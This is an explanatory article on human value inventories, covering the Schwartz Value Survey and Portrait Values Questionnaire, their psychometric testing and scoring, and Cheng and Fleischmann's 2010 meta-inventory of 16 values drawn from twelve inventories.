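# Meta-inventories of human values and their use in comparing the values of populations and AI systems

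## What a value inventory is and what a meta-inventory adds

In social science, a value is something a person or group holds important in life and uses to guide judgement and action across many situations. Freedom, wealth, honesty and obedience are standard examples. A value inventory is a fixed list of values, usually with questions that measure how important each one is to the person answering. Psychologists built the best-known inventories to compare individuals and, later, whole countries. Management researchers built others to study what executives and employees care about, and in the 2020s computer scientists began putting the same questions to AI language models. A meta-inventory combines the values from several inventories into one list.

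Any comparison of two groups that uses such a list depends on choices its author made before anyone answered a question, starting with what counts as a value.

### What counts as a value

Three definitions recur in this literature, and they do not quite agree. In the oldest, *Values and Value-Orientations*, the anthropologist Kluckhohn (1951) defined a value as a conception of "the desirable", held by an individual or a group, that influences the means and ends they select. By "the desirable" he meant what people think it proper to want, as opposed to what they merely want. In his example, a football player badly wants to get drunk after his first big game but feels loyalty to his team, and only the loyalty is a value. Kluckhohn allowed that people may never have put a value into words, so that an observer has to infer it from what they approve of and avoid. But he insisted that the observer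 be able to state it in terms the person could accept or reject, and without that condition a questionnaire about values would make little sense.

The psychologist Milton Rokeach, whose 1973 questionnaire many later authors borrowed from, defined a value as an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some end-state of life, is preferable to its opposite. He listed 18 ways of behaving, such as honesty, and 18 end-states, such as a world at peace.

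The third definition drops Rokeach's division of values into ways of behaving and end-states. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defined values as "desirable transsituational goals, varying in importance", which serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or other social entity. He had found no sign of two kinds of value in how people's answers correlated. He also cited a study by Weishut in which 166 Israeli teachers rated 16 values, each phrased both ways, and gave virtually the same ratings to both phrasings.

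Whether a value is a belief or a goal matters less than it might seem. *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values* (Cheng and Fleischmann, 2010) groups Schwartz with Rokeach as someone who defines values as beliefs, but the passage it reprints is Schwartz's summary of what earlier writers agreed on, and his own definition comes a page later. His more recent summary, *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022), uses both words, describing values as beliefs tied to feeling that refer to goals that motivate action.

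The important disagreement between Kluckhohn and Schwartz is about pleasure. Under Kluckhohn's definition, pleasure is a value only for someone who thinks it is right to pursue it. Schwartz gives pleasure its own category, hedonism, and asks respondents how much it guides their lives. Someone who pursues pleasure but thinks it is wrong to do so might therefore score high on hedonism in Schwartz's questionnaire without holding pleasure as a value in Kluckhohn's sense.

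Values are also easy to confuse with attitudes and preferences. An attitude is a feeling for or against a particular thing, such as the preference for blue ties that Schwartz gives as an example, whereas a value such as independence bears on work, marriage and politics. Kluckhohn drew the line differently. In his example, Smith has a mere preference if he simply likes spinach better than broccoli, but that preference becomes a value if he defends it by citing spinach's vitamins. Schwartz requires values to apply across situations, so he would presumably call health the value and the liking for spinach an attitude. Researchers who compile inventories have sensibly sided with Schwartz, since a list that included every defended preference would be unmanageably long. Researchers also readily describe the values of a whole society but, as *Values* (2015) observes, seldom treat attitudes as belonging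 to a group.

A norm is a rule about what people must do in a given kind of situation. Kluckhohn's example is the rule that Americans drive on the right side of the street, which he traces to the high value their culture puts on human life. The British could give the same reason for driving on the left.

Thirst is a need, since it drives a person to water whatever she believes about water and involves no standard of what is proper. Security is harder to classify. Kluckhohn quotes a Cornell research group that treated it as a need that widely different values can meet, whereas Schwartz lists it as a value.

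A personality trait is a regular tendency in how someone behaves, such as extraversion. Someone may be talkative without thinking talkativeness is important, or value self-discipline above most things despite being very disorganised.

### Items, categories and dimensions

The smallest part of an inventory is the item. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual definition from psychology, which is a specific stimulus that prompts a person to give a response that a researcher can score. In practice, an item is a question, a statement or a single word. Items that express the same value form a category, and the researcher typically averages a respondent's answers to them to get one score. In Schwartz's survey, for instance, the items "politeness", "obedient", "self-discipline" and "honoring of parents and elders" make up conformity, one of his ten categories. Categories can also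 be placed along broad dimensions. Conformity lies towards the conservation end of the dimension between openness to change and conservation.

Authors use these words loosely, which causes confusion about how many values an inventory contains. Schwartz calls a category a "value type" and an item a "value". Cheng and Fleischmann sometimes call categories "value items". Schwartz's 1994 survey covers 56 items and ten categories, so authors can correctly describe it as covering either 56 values or ten.

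Cheng and Fleischmann count a list of values as an inventory only if it provides categories. They exclude schemes that offer only broad dimensions, such as the four on which the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede compared work values, which include power distance and individualism versus collectivism. Such schemes are too coarse to identify whether a speaker at a public hearing is appealing to honesty or to fairness.

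### Ranking and rating

Rokeach asked people to rank the 18 values on each of his lists in order of importance, so they could not call all the values equally important. Ranking one list settles 153 comparisons between pairs of values, and every respondent's ranks for that list add up to 171. However, the researcher learns only the order, and can't tell whether a respondent considers the last value slightly less important than the others or detests it.

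Schwartz had people rate values instead of ranking them. Each respondent scores each value from −1 (opposed to the respondent's own values) through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz gave several reasons for using ratings. They allow longer lists (ranking his 56 values would take 1,540 paired comparisons), and local researchers can add values without affecting the scores of the others. People can also give the same score to values they consider equally important. The negative score lets them reject a value outright, which matters across cultures because one people may condemn a goal that another admires.

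He also argued that rating is closer to how people choose, since they seldom compare all their values and pick one. Ball-Rokeach and Loges disagreed with him in the same issue of the journal. He argued too that some values are hard to compare, such as health, which is personal, and social order, which is not, and that rating spares people the comparison. It does spare respondents, but a researcher who reports that health scored 6 and social order 5 is still comparing the two.

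The known weakness of rating is that people use scales differently. If one respondent mostly gives sixes and sevens and another rarely goes above four, a five from the first means something different from a five from the second. To address this, Schwartz had respondents read through each list, then pick and rate their most and least important values before rating the rest. This anchors both ends of the scale but does less to correct for people who rate everything in between generously.

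### Where the lists come from

Cheng and Fleischmann sort inventories into three groups by origin. In the first, an author derives the list from theory alone. In 1962, for example, Bernthal reasoned that a manager's decisions affect four levels (the firm, the economic system, society and the individual) and assigned values to each, from profits for the firm to human dignity for the individual.

Other authors start from data. In 1965, Scott asked college students which traits they admired in other people and built twelve categories from their answers. The categories reflect that sample, since they include academic achievement and social skills but not national security.

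The remaining approach is to begin with a theory and test it on data, as Schwartz did with his survey. He had allowed for an eleventh category, spirituality, but its items formed a recognisable group in only 42% of his samples, and he concluded that it was not reliable across cultures.

Cheng and Fleischmann's sorting of inventories by origin is rougher than the labels suggest. They classify Rokeach's list under theory and say that he chose his values largely by intuition after reading the literature. According to Schwartz, Rokeach also drew on interviews with people in Michigan and shortened the list partly by checking which values were least correlated. Cheng and Fleischmann place McDonald and Gandz's 1991 list of organisational values under theory tested on data, but they also report that McDonald and Gandz began with 45 interviews and drew 358 items from them. One word is usually not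 enough to describe a list's origin, which is worth knowing because it helps readers see where to look for gaps.

### Why combine lists, and how

By 1980 there were several of these lists, and Hofstede objected that nobody had defined the universe of human values and that "each author has made his or her own subjective selection" from it, with little consensus (quoted in Cheng and Fleischmann). Rokeach wanted his 36 values to be comprehensive and universally applicable, but had acknowledged that he could not yet claim they were.

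The lists that Cheng and Fleischmann compared support Hofstede's point. The shortest has four values. The longest, which England drew up for business managers in 1967, has 66 concepts, including "customers" and "labor unions", which are not values under any definition given above. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (2021) still reports no general agreement on how many values there are or how to model them.

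Differences in wording between inventories cause as much trouble for comparing groups as differences in length. If one team finds that engineers score high on "autonomy" and another finds that nurses score high on "independence", somebody has to decide whether the two words name the same value. A meta-inventory can provide one public set of these decisions for many lists, or it can collect the lists in one place and leave the decisions to its users.

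One of the two forms of meta-inventory merges existing lists by grouping similar values under a common name. Cheng and Fleischmann merged twelve inventories into 16 categories this way, placing both autonomy and independence under freedom. The resulting list is short enough for a person to keep in mind while marking the values in a text. But every merger requires judging that two authors meant the same thing, rarer values drop out, and the new category has no tested questions of its own.

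The other form of meta-inventory keeps every value from its sources, along with the questions originally written for it. ValueBench, which Ren and colleagues call a "comprehensive meta-inventory of values", does this for 44 questionnaires and 453 values. This form also preserves the overlaps between values and the original authors' different ideas of what belongs on a list. For example, ValueBench includes extraversion, the trait used as a contrast above, because some of its sources are personality questionnaires.

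An alternative to both forms is to fit everyone else's values into one good theory. Schwartz claimed that virtually every item on the lists he had seen from different cultures could go into one of his ten categories. If he is right, a meta-inventory is useful more for convenience than for discovery. But categories as broad as "universalism" and "security" can hold many different values, so being able to place an item in one does not show that little is lost by doing so.

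The maker of a meta-inventory pools existing lists of values and needs no respondents. This differs from a meta-analysis, in which a researcher takes studies that measured the same thing, such as the correlation between age and respect for tradition, and pools their results into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise studies. Cheng and Fleischmann confusingly call their comparison of the twelve inventories a "meta-analysis", but they combine no results. They report that freedom appears in nine of the twelve, which doesn't measure how many people care about freedom, or how much.

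### What people value and what is worth valuing

Philosophers would add that, even with a better list, a researcher can use an inventory to answer only the descriptive question of what people consider important, not the normative question of whether those things deserve that importance. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (2024) mentions, alongside the surveys, philosophical disputes about whether a thing is good in itself or only for what it brings, whether there is one fundamental value or several, and whether some values can never be traded against others. Survey ratings do not settle these disputes, even when many people give the same rating.

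By "desirable," Kluckhohn means what a person or group thinks it right to want, which is a fact about them. The word is easily misread as meaning what is truly worth wanting. Wide agreement doesn't make something worth wanting either. For long stretches of history most societies accepted slavery, and a well-run survey in any of them would have recorded that acceptance accurately, but the acceptance did not make slavery right.

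Frequent listing is even weaker evidence, because people who write inventories read one another's work. Kahle and colleagues drew their List of Values, a nine-item questionnaire for consumer research, partly from Rokeach's inventory, so the appearance of "self-respect" in both may well reflect only Rokeach's decision to include it. Cheng and Fleischmann found wealth in six of their twelve inventories and obedience in four, but that is no reason to think wealth is more worthy than obedience.

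Kluckhohn himself did not accept so sharp a split. In *The Scientific Study of Values and Contemporary Civilization*, Kluckhohn (1958) called the separation of nature and values unfortunate and suspected that it began as a truce in the nineteenth-century quarrel between science and religion. He argued that researchers can describe values as objectively as any other cultural fact, that they can say which means serve a given end, and that relativists were wrong to conclude from the variety of moral codes that no values are common to all peoples. These points can be granted, but advice about means still takes the end as given, and showing that all peoples share a value does not show that they should hold it. Kluckhohn conceded in the same lecture that science "in and of itself" would not solve the problems of value.

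## The Schwartz Value Survey and its circle of values

Schwartz designed his questionnaire to fill a gap in Rokeach's, which was not based on a theory of what kinds of value exist. In the Rokeach Value Survey, respondents rank 18 end-states, called terminal values, separately from 18 ways of behaving, called instrumental values. Rokeach had picked values that overlapped as little as possible. Unsurprisingly, as Schwartz recounts, Rokeach concluded in 1973 that the 36 values were unlikely to be "effectively reduced to some smaller number of factors".

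Like Rokeach, Schwartz wanted to be able to compare the values of any two countries. He also kept the format of two lists, with 30 values phrased as nouns and 26 as adjectives. But he replaced ranking with rating, and he wanted to use a theory to work out what a questionnaire has to cover.

Schwartz's theory starts from three requirements that every society has to meet: satisfying people's biological needs, coordinating how they interact, and keeping groups alive. Values are these requirements turned into goals that people can talk about. Conformity, for instance, comes from the requirements of coordination and group survival, since both would fail if people never restrained impulses that hurt others. Self-direction comes partly from a biological need for mastery.

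This way of deriving values leaves plenty of room for judgement. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) reported seven types of value, including "maturity" and "enjoyment", in samples from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United States. In *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), Schwartz used data from 20 countries and expanded the list to ten.

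### Ten values in a circle

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) has three levels: items, values and higher-order groups. It has 56 items (57 in a later version), of which 52 represent the ten values and four were included to look for spirituality. Broad values have more items than narrow ones, so universalism has eight and hedonism has two. The ten values fall into four higher-order groups, which form two pairs of opposites. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement (the pursuit of one's own success and dominance) opposes self-transcendence (concern for others).

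| Value | Central goal | Some of its items | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | creativity, curious, freedom | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life, an exciting life | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | pleasure, enjoying life | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
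| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society | successful, capable, ambitious | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | social power, authority, wealth | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society | national security, social order, clean | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble, accepting my portion in life | Conservation |
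| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social rules | politeness, obedient, self-discipline | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one sees often | helpful, honest, forgiving | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | equality, social justice, protecting the environment | Self-transcendence |

Some of Schwartz's values are hard to tell apart. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that achievement is about performing well in actual dealings with people, while power is about holding a dominant position. Conformity means deferring to people such as parents and bosses, whose expectations may change, while tradition means deferring to fixed customs. A benevolent person and a conformist may both be helpful, but the conformist helps to avoid trouble.

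The rows follow the order of Schwartz's circle of values, so universalism in the last row is next to self-direction in the first. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition further from the centre. A person can pursue neighbouring values with the same action. For example, working for a promotion serves both achievement and power. But it may leave less time to help a colleague, so achievement and benevolence sit on opposite sides of the circle.

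Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, says that researchers can divide the circle arbitrarily into as many or as few values as they find useful, much as people divide the colour wheel. The circle also doesn't specify which values a person cares about most, so a monk and a stockbroker could both fit it perfectly while having opposite priorities.

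### How ratings become a map

Schwartz tested the circle by examining how ratings vary together across respondents. If people who rate "an exciting life" unusually high also tend to rate "a varied life" unusually high, the two items correlate positively, whatever their average ratings. Schwartz used the correlations between every pair of the 56 items, 1,540 in each sample.

A computer program then places the 56 items as points on a flat map, with more highly correlated items closer together. This technique, smallest space analysis, is a form of multidimensional scaling that uses only the order of the correlations. Suppose that "daring" correlates at 0.6 with "an exciting life", at 0.1 with "honest" and at −0.3 with "obedient". The program should put "daring" closest to "an exciting life" and furthest from "obedient". Two dimensions are usually too few to do this for every item at once, so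 the map is approximate.

The program has no information about the ten values, which researchers add afterwards by drawing boundaries around groups of points. Schwartz generally accepted a region as confirming a value if he had judged beforehand that at least 70% of the items in it could express that value. He then divided the map into wedges from a common centre and counted the "moves", or swaps of neighbouring wedges, needed to put them in the predicted order. For example, if hedonism appeared between stimulation and self-direction, that would be one move.

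Several patterns would have counted against Schwartz's theory. The items for one value could have scattered across the map, or items from opposite values, such as power and universalism, could have landed in the same region. The order of the regions could have matched the predicted order no better than chance, which in practice meant that it took seven or more moves to make them match. Items added by local researchers could also have formed new regions, which would have suggested that the list of ten values was incomplete.

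By 1993 Schwartz had data on 25,863 people in 97 samples from 44 countries. Schoolteachers or university students made up 83 of the samples. Openness opposed conservation in 96 samples, and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence in 94. The detailed order around the circle was less consistent. Ten samples matched the predicted order exactly and more than half needed fewer than two moves to match it, but a sample of Taiwanese teachers needed seven. The fit was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. Local researchers had added values in 19 samples, but the only new region to appear was a group of four values about good citizenship, found among Polish teachers but not Polish students.

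All ten values formed separate regions in only 29% of samples. Schwartz also counts a sample as a success if two neighbouring values merge, because he expects the boundaries between values to be gradual. By that standard, 84% of samples pass. This is a fair reading of his theory, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both a merger of security and conformity and a clear split between them count in its favour. Schwartz also moved tradition behind conformity because of the first 36 samples, so those samples aren't independent evidence for that part of the circle.

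The positions of individual items also varied. "Self-respect" fell in the achievement region in only 36% of samples, so it probably means different things in different places. Schwartz recommends comparing countries only on items whose meaning is similar across cultures.

### A stricter test

Another weakness of these maps is that multidimensional scaling is biased towards producing circles. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, cite earlier work showing this, and they fitted a mathematical model of a circle instead. In their model each value has an angle, and the correlation between two values falls as the angle between them grows to 180 degrees. The model allows uneven spacing because Schwartz never claimed that the values were evenly spaced. Once a program has found the best angles, researchers can measure how far the model's correlations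 are from the real ones. Steinmetz and colleagues used the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which is zero for a perfect fit, and accepted anything below .06.

Steinmetz and colleagues collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, covering 251,239 people in 65 countries. The tables came from 88 studies and from the biennial European Social Survey. Because the tables differed too much to pool, they sorted them into eight clusters with similar correlations and tested each cluster separately.

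Three clusters did well on both statistical fit and the order of the values. The first consisted mostly of students, many from Latin Europe and Latin America (RMSEA .046). The second consisted mostly of German-speaking and Nordic samples from the European Social Survey (RMSEA .057). The third was mixed, with many samples from Latin Europe and English-speaking countries (RMSEA .000). Together, the three clusters include just under half of the respondents.

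Two clusters, with more than a third of the respondents, clearly failed (.080 and .092). One consisted mainly of Eastern European samples from the European Social Survey. The other drew on every region and included seven of the eight tables from sub-Saharan Africa. In both, openness and self-enhancement were grouped on one side, with conservation and self-transcendence on the other. Openness still opposed conservation and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence, but the two oppositions had merged into one. People who valued independence tended to value power too, and people who valued equality tended to value obedience. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that these respondents may have divided values into modern and traditional ones. They don't think region alone explains it, since other Eastern European studies came closer to the circle.

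Of the remaining three clusters, two had the values in nearly the right order, but one of these fitted badly (RMSEA = .094) and the software could not compute a fit measure for the other. The third, where SVS studies were most common, had a good RMSEA (.038), but all ten values fell in one half of the circle and even opposite values correlated at .62. Steinmetz and colleagues suspect that a response style caused this. If some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, every value will correlate positively with every other.

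This test also has problems, since only 60 of the 230 authors whom Steinmetz and colleagues asked for data sent any, and the samples within most clusters still differed a lot from one another. It is still a harder test than drawing boundaries on a map. This evidence supports the circle as a good approximation for many Western samples, but not as a universal structure.

### From words to portraits

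The SVS asks people to rate abstract words, which assumes that they have already thought about their values in those terms. It is also awkward to give online, since respondents have to read through each list before rating anything. Schwartz's later Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) instead describes people, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One of the portraits for hedonism reads: "Having a good time is important to her. She likes to 'spoil' herself." Men get the same portraits with male pronouns.

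The original version has 40 items and takes most people four to eight minutes. A 21-item version has been part of the European Social Survey since 2002, with three items for universalism and two for each of the other nine values. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), which contains the proposal for this version, says that surveys usually measured values through separate sets of attitude questions on topics such as religion, work and politics, which gave a piecemeal picture. The University of Texas's *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* describes two even shorter versions, one with 20 items and one with ten, or one item per value.

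Portraits are easier to answer than abstract words, but most of those in the 40- and 21-item versions have two sentences, and a respondent may agree with only one of them. One item for power describes someone who wants respect from others and wants people to do what she says. A respondent who wants respect but dislikes giving orders can't answer it accurately.

### Nineteen values

Schwartz had said in 1992 that dividing the circle into ten was arbitrary and that a better division might replace it. Twenty years later, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, proposed one with 19 values:

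- Self-direction became independence of thought and independence of action.
- Power became dominance over people and control of resources, and concern for one's public image became a separate value, face.
- Security split into personal and societal security.
- Conformity split into following rules and not upsetting other people.
- Tradition lost its items about modesty, which became humility.
- Benevolence split into caring for the people close to one and being dependable.
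- Universalism split into concern for equality and justice, protection of nature, and tolerance.
- Stimulation, hedonism and achievement each stayed whole.

Narrower values can show where an effect comes from, which a broad score can hide. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study from Italy, Spain and Germany in which people who cared about societal security were much more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, while caring about personal security made no difference. A single security score could have led researchers to mistake worry about social order for fear about personal safety.

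To measure the 19 values, Schwartz and colleagues wrote a new PVQ with 57 items, three per value, and cut each portrait to one sentence. They tested it on 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them students, using confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether the items written for each value vary together as predicted. After they dropped nine items and moved one to another value, the fit was acceptable for people who answered on a six-point scale (RMSEA .040) and slightly poorer for those who answered on an 11-point scale (.052). They chose which items to drop using the same data, so the fit would probably be a little worse in a new sample.

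The data supported the 19 values more clearly than their predicted order. Schwartz and colleagues had placed universalism next to self-direction, as in the original circle, but benevolence and universalism swapped places in all 15 samples. In three of those samples, the tolerance component of universalism still stayed next to self-direction. Earlier PVQ data showed the same reversal in about half the samples, so chance seems unlikely to explain it.

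Nineteen need not be the final number of values either. *RECSM Working Paper Number 9* argues for 15, based on PVQ data from two samples. Schwartz and colleagues thought health might be a further value, because the SVS item for it fell well away from security in 45% of 255 samples. Two inventories can therefore differ in length because they divide the same range of values differently, even if neither covers a value that the other misses.

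### Centred scores

Researchers calculate a centred score for each value by subtracting a person's average rating of all the items from that person's score for the value. This corrects for people who rate nearly everything high or nearly everything low.

Suppose a questionnaire has just four items, one per value, and two people answer on the PVQ's scale from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"):

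| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben's ratings | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ana's centred scores | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Ben's centred scores | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Ana rates everything two points higher than Ben, but they have the same priorities, so their centred scores are identical. If Ana just tends to give high ratings, researchers want this result. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the 21-item PVQ, recommends centred scores for comparing people or groups because a value's importance relative to its opposites drives attitudes and behaviour.

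Centred scores, however, show only relative importance. Ana may give higher ratings because she cares more than Ben about all four things, not because she is a generous rater, and centring erases that difference too. She said that someone who wants power was somewhat like her, and Ben said that such a person was not like him, yet they get the same score for power. The scores also depend on one another. If Ben's rating of benevolence later rises from 4 to 6, his average becomes 3.5 and his centred score for power drops from −1 to −1.5, although he feels the same about power. Similarly, a country may have a low centred score for tradition because its people care little about tradition or because they care a great deal about everything else.

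Centring makes Schwartz's ratings somewhat like Rokeach's ranks, because each person's centred item ratings always add up to a fixed total, zero. The centred ratings still show the size of the gaps between values, but they lose the absolute level of importance, which was one of the advantages of ratings over ranks.

Because the centred scores add up to zero, anything that correlates positively with some values must correlate negatively with others. In the 2012 round of the European Social Survey, GESIS found that religiosity correlated positively with tradition (.27), conformity (.13) and security (.08), negatively with power (−.08), achievement (−.10), hedonism and stimulation (both −.14) and self-direction (−.11), and slightly positively with universalism (.04) and benevolence (.06). The zero total doesn't require the correlations to fall and rise again smoothly around the circle, so this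 pattern is modest but real evidence for Schwartz's order.

GESIS advises using raw rather than centred scores in factor analyses and in regressions that include several values. Another correction, given on the University of Texas page, is to keep the raw scores and control for each person's average rating in the analysis.

### How reliable the scores are

Centring does nothing about a different problem, which is that the items for one value may not agree with each other. The usual measure of their agreement is Cronbach's alpha. It is 1 when the items for a value line up perfectly, and researchers commonly want at least .70. Schwartz gives these averages for his four questionnaires, where the PVQ-RR is the revised form of the 57-item PVQ:

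| Questionnaire | Items | Average alpha of the ten values | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 | .61 | .54 to .71 |
| PVQ, 40 items | 40 | .64 | .47 to .75 |
| PVQ, 21 items | 21 | .57 | .41 to .70 |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | .77 | .62 to .84 |

Scored for 19 values, the PVQ-RR averages .72, with a low of .48.

The 21-item PVQ is the least reliable of the four, but it has supplied some of the largest samples, through the European Social Survey. In the 2012 round, with 54,673 people in 29 countries, GESIS found alphas of .50 for self-direction, .48 for power and .40 for tradition. In Denmark the alpha for tradition was .15, which means that its two items were almost uncorrelated. One describes a person who is humble and modest, the other a person who follows the customs of her religion or family, and presumably many Danes fit only one of these descriptions.

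GESIS replies that two items can't produce a high alpha if they are meant to cover different sides of a broad value, and that the scores still relate to age, education and religiosity much as Schwartz predicted. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and also judged the psychometric properties of the 21-item version acceptable, though they warn against comparing countries' average scores on almost any personality measure. Random error mostly cancels out in the average of a large sample, so a low alpha matters more when describing one person than when describing a country. But averaging doesn't fix a score that mixes two different things. Two countries could have the same score for tradition because people in one are modest and people in the other are devout.

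Tradition became much more reliable when Schwartz and colleagues moved the modesty items out of it. Its alpha averaged .83 across their 15 samples, the highest of the ten values. Humility, now measured separately, was the least reliable of the 19. The researchers estimated that real differences in humility accounted for only about 40% of the variation in its scores on the six-point scale, and only about 23% on the 11-point scale.

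## The 2010 meta-inventory built from twelve value inventories

Schwartz's questionnaires only work on people who agree to fill them in. Cheng and Fleischmann, information scientists at the University of Maryland, wanted to identify values in texts such as speeches and testimony at public hearings, where speakers may reveal, knowingly or not, values they would keep out of a survey. The usual method is content analysis, in which people called coders read a text and sort its passages into categories. But a coder can hardly check every sentence against Schwartz's 56 items, and researchers had designed most other inventories for surveys too. In 2010, Cheng and Fleischmann therefore combined twelve inventories into a list of 16 values, which they hoped would suit both coders and survey researchers.

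### The twelve sources

Besides Hofstede's dimensions of work values, Cheng and Fleischmann left out two other well-known schemes as too general. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart's World Values Survey compares countries on two dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression. The psychologist Gordon Allport and his colleagues sorted values into six types: theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious.

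It makes sense to exclude Inglehart's two dimensions, which are far too broad for labelling a sentence. Excluding Allport's scheme is harder to justify. His types are categories, and there are more of them than the four values in the Comparative Emphasis Scale, which Cheng and Fleischmann included. "Religious" is also not obviously vaguer than "the good life", which they accepted from Bernthal. Including Allport's scheme would probably have given wealth and spirituality one more source each.

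The table lists the twelve inventories used to build the meta-inventory. The number of values in each comes from Cheng's 2012 doctoral dissertation, *Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*.

| Inventory | Author and year | Purpose | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value hierarchy for management decisions | Bernthal, 1962 | Explaining managers' decisions | 14 |
| Personal Value Scale | Scott, 1965 | Finding out which personal traits people consider ideal | 12 |
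| Personal Values Questionnaire | England, 1967 | Studying the values of business managers | 66 |
| Rokeach Value Survey | Rokeach, 1973 | Connecting values with behaviour | 36 |
| Comparative Emphasis Scale | Ravlin and Meglino, 1987 | Studying how work values affect perception and decisions | 4 |
| Managerial moral standards | Bird and Waters, 1987 | Studying managers' moral standards at work | 7 |
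| List of Values | Kahle and colleagues, 1988 | Measuring consumers' attitudes and behaviour | 9 |
| Shared values in organisations | McDonald and Gandz, 1991 | Relating employees' values to what organisations need | 24 |
| Schwartz Value Survey | Schwartz, 1994 | Finding values that hold across cultures | 56 |
| Life Values Inventory | Crace and Brown, 1995 | Assessing the values that guide people's decisions | 14 |
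| Workplace spirituality values | Jurkiewicz and Giacalone, 2004 | Relating workers' values to organisational performance | 10 |
| Value Sensitive Design | Friedman and colleagues, 2006 | Taking human values into account in designing technology | 13 |

Cheng and Fleischmann say that the selection is "by no means exhaustive", and they describe no systematic search for inventories.

### From 265 entries to 16 values

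The twelve inventories have 265 entries between them. Cheng and Fleischmann cut these down with three rules:

- An entry had to fit their definition, under which values "serve as guiding principles of what people consider important in life".
- They grouped entries that express similar concepts under one name.
- They kept a group only if at least five of the twelve inventories contained it.

They call the threshold of five a rule of thumb and give no reason for choosing it.

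The definition excluded all 17 groups of people in England's questionnaire, such as "customers" and "my boss", from the final list. But Cheng and Fleischmann did not apply it strictly. They counted "Production and distribution of goods and services", from Bernthal's list, towards the value they call competence, even though it is something an economy does.

"Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values" describes setting a threshold for how many inventories a value must appear in, and then grouping similar values. Cheng and Fleischmann can't have worked in that order, because nobody can count how many inventories contain freedom before deciding whether "autonomy" and "independence" are other names for it. Cheng later put the grouping first.

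The grouping produced 48 concepts, of which 16 reached the threshold:

| Value | Number of sources | Some of the entries it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 9 | autonomy, independence, liberalism |
| Helpfulness | 9 | concern for others, benevolence, social welfare |
| Accomplishment | 8 | achievement, success, self-realisation |
| Honesty | 8 | integrity, openness, informed consent |
| Self-respect | 8 | human dignity, status, social recognition |
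| Broad-mindedness | 6 | tolerance, adaptability, receptivity |
| Creativity | 6 | imaginative, curious, a varied life |
| Equality | 6 | social equality, fair treatment, freedom from bias |
| Intelligence | 6 | logic, wisdom, objective analysis |
| Responsibility | 6 | accountability, corporate social responsibility |
| Social order | 6 | respect for law, organisational stability, a world at peace |
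| Wealth | 6 | money, profits, economy |
| Competence | 5 | capable, skill, high productivity |
| Justice | 5 | fairness, social justice |
| Security | 5 | family security, national security, survival |
| Spirituality | 5 | religion, devout, inner harmony |

The 32 rejected concepts include health, loyalty, power, privacy, obedience, pleasure and respect for tradition. They also include "horning", presumably a misprint for honouring one's parents and elders.

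### Freedom, competence and spirituality

Nine of the twelve inventories are sources for freedom, but only three (Rokeach, Schwartz and Bernthal) use the word "freedom" for the entry counted. The others use "autonomy" or "independence", and England also uses "liberalism". These words are related but differ in meaning. In Schwartz's survey, "freedom" means freedom of action and thought, while "independent" means self-reliant. Someone who is proud of never having asked for help is independent in this sense, but may be happy for the government to ban books. Liberalism differs even more, since it is a political outlook that involves more than freedom.

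Cheng and Fleischmann considered what values mean as well as how they are worded, and correctly put "freedom from bias", from Value Sensitive Design, under equality rather than freedom. Their broad freedom category is defensible too, but a researcher who finds that one group appeals to freedom more than another still has to check which kind of freedom each group means.

The competence category includes both qualities of people and goals of companies. Rokeach and Schwartz contribute "capable", and England contributes "ability" and "skill", but also "organizational efficiency" and "industry leadership". An employee can value her own skill without caring whether her employer leads the industry. Cheng and Fleischmann group such entries together because, in their view, competence implies a range of skill, knowledge or ability. They reasonably concluded that Bird and Waters's "organizational responsibility"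 is closer to competence than to responsibility, since Bird and Waters define it as making decisions that reduce waste, increase efficiency and serve the organisation's interests.

Cheng and Fleischmann seem not to have checked definitions so carefully elsewhere. In *Organisational cultural diagnosis*, Burchell and Saele use McDonald and Gandz's values to survey a New Zealand transport firm, and define "economy" as being thrifty and "orderliness" as being neat, tidy and well organised. Cheng and Fleischmann count economy as wealth, although thrifty people may not want to be rich. They count orderliness as social order, alongside respect for the law, although personal tidiness has little to do with the stability of society. Orderliness is much closer to Schwartz's "clean", which he defines as "neat, tidy" and lists separately from social order. Without these two entries, wealth and social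 order would have only five sources each, just enough to stay on the list.

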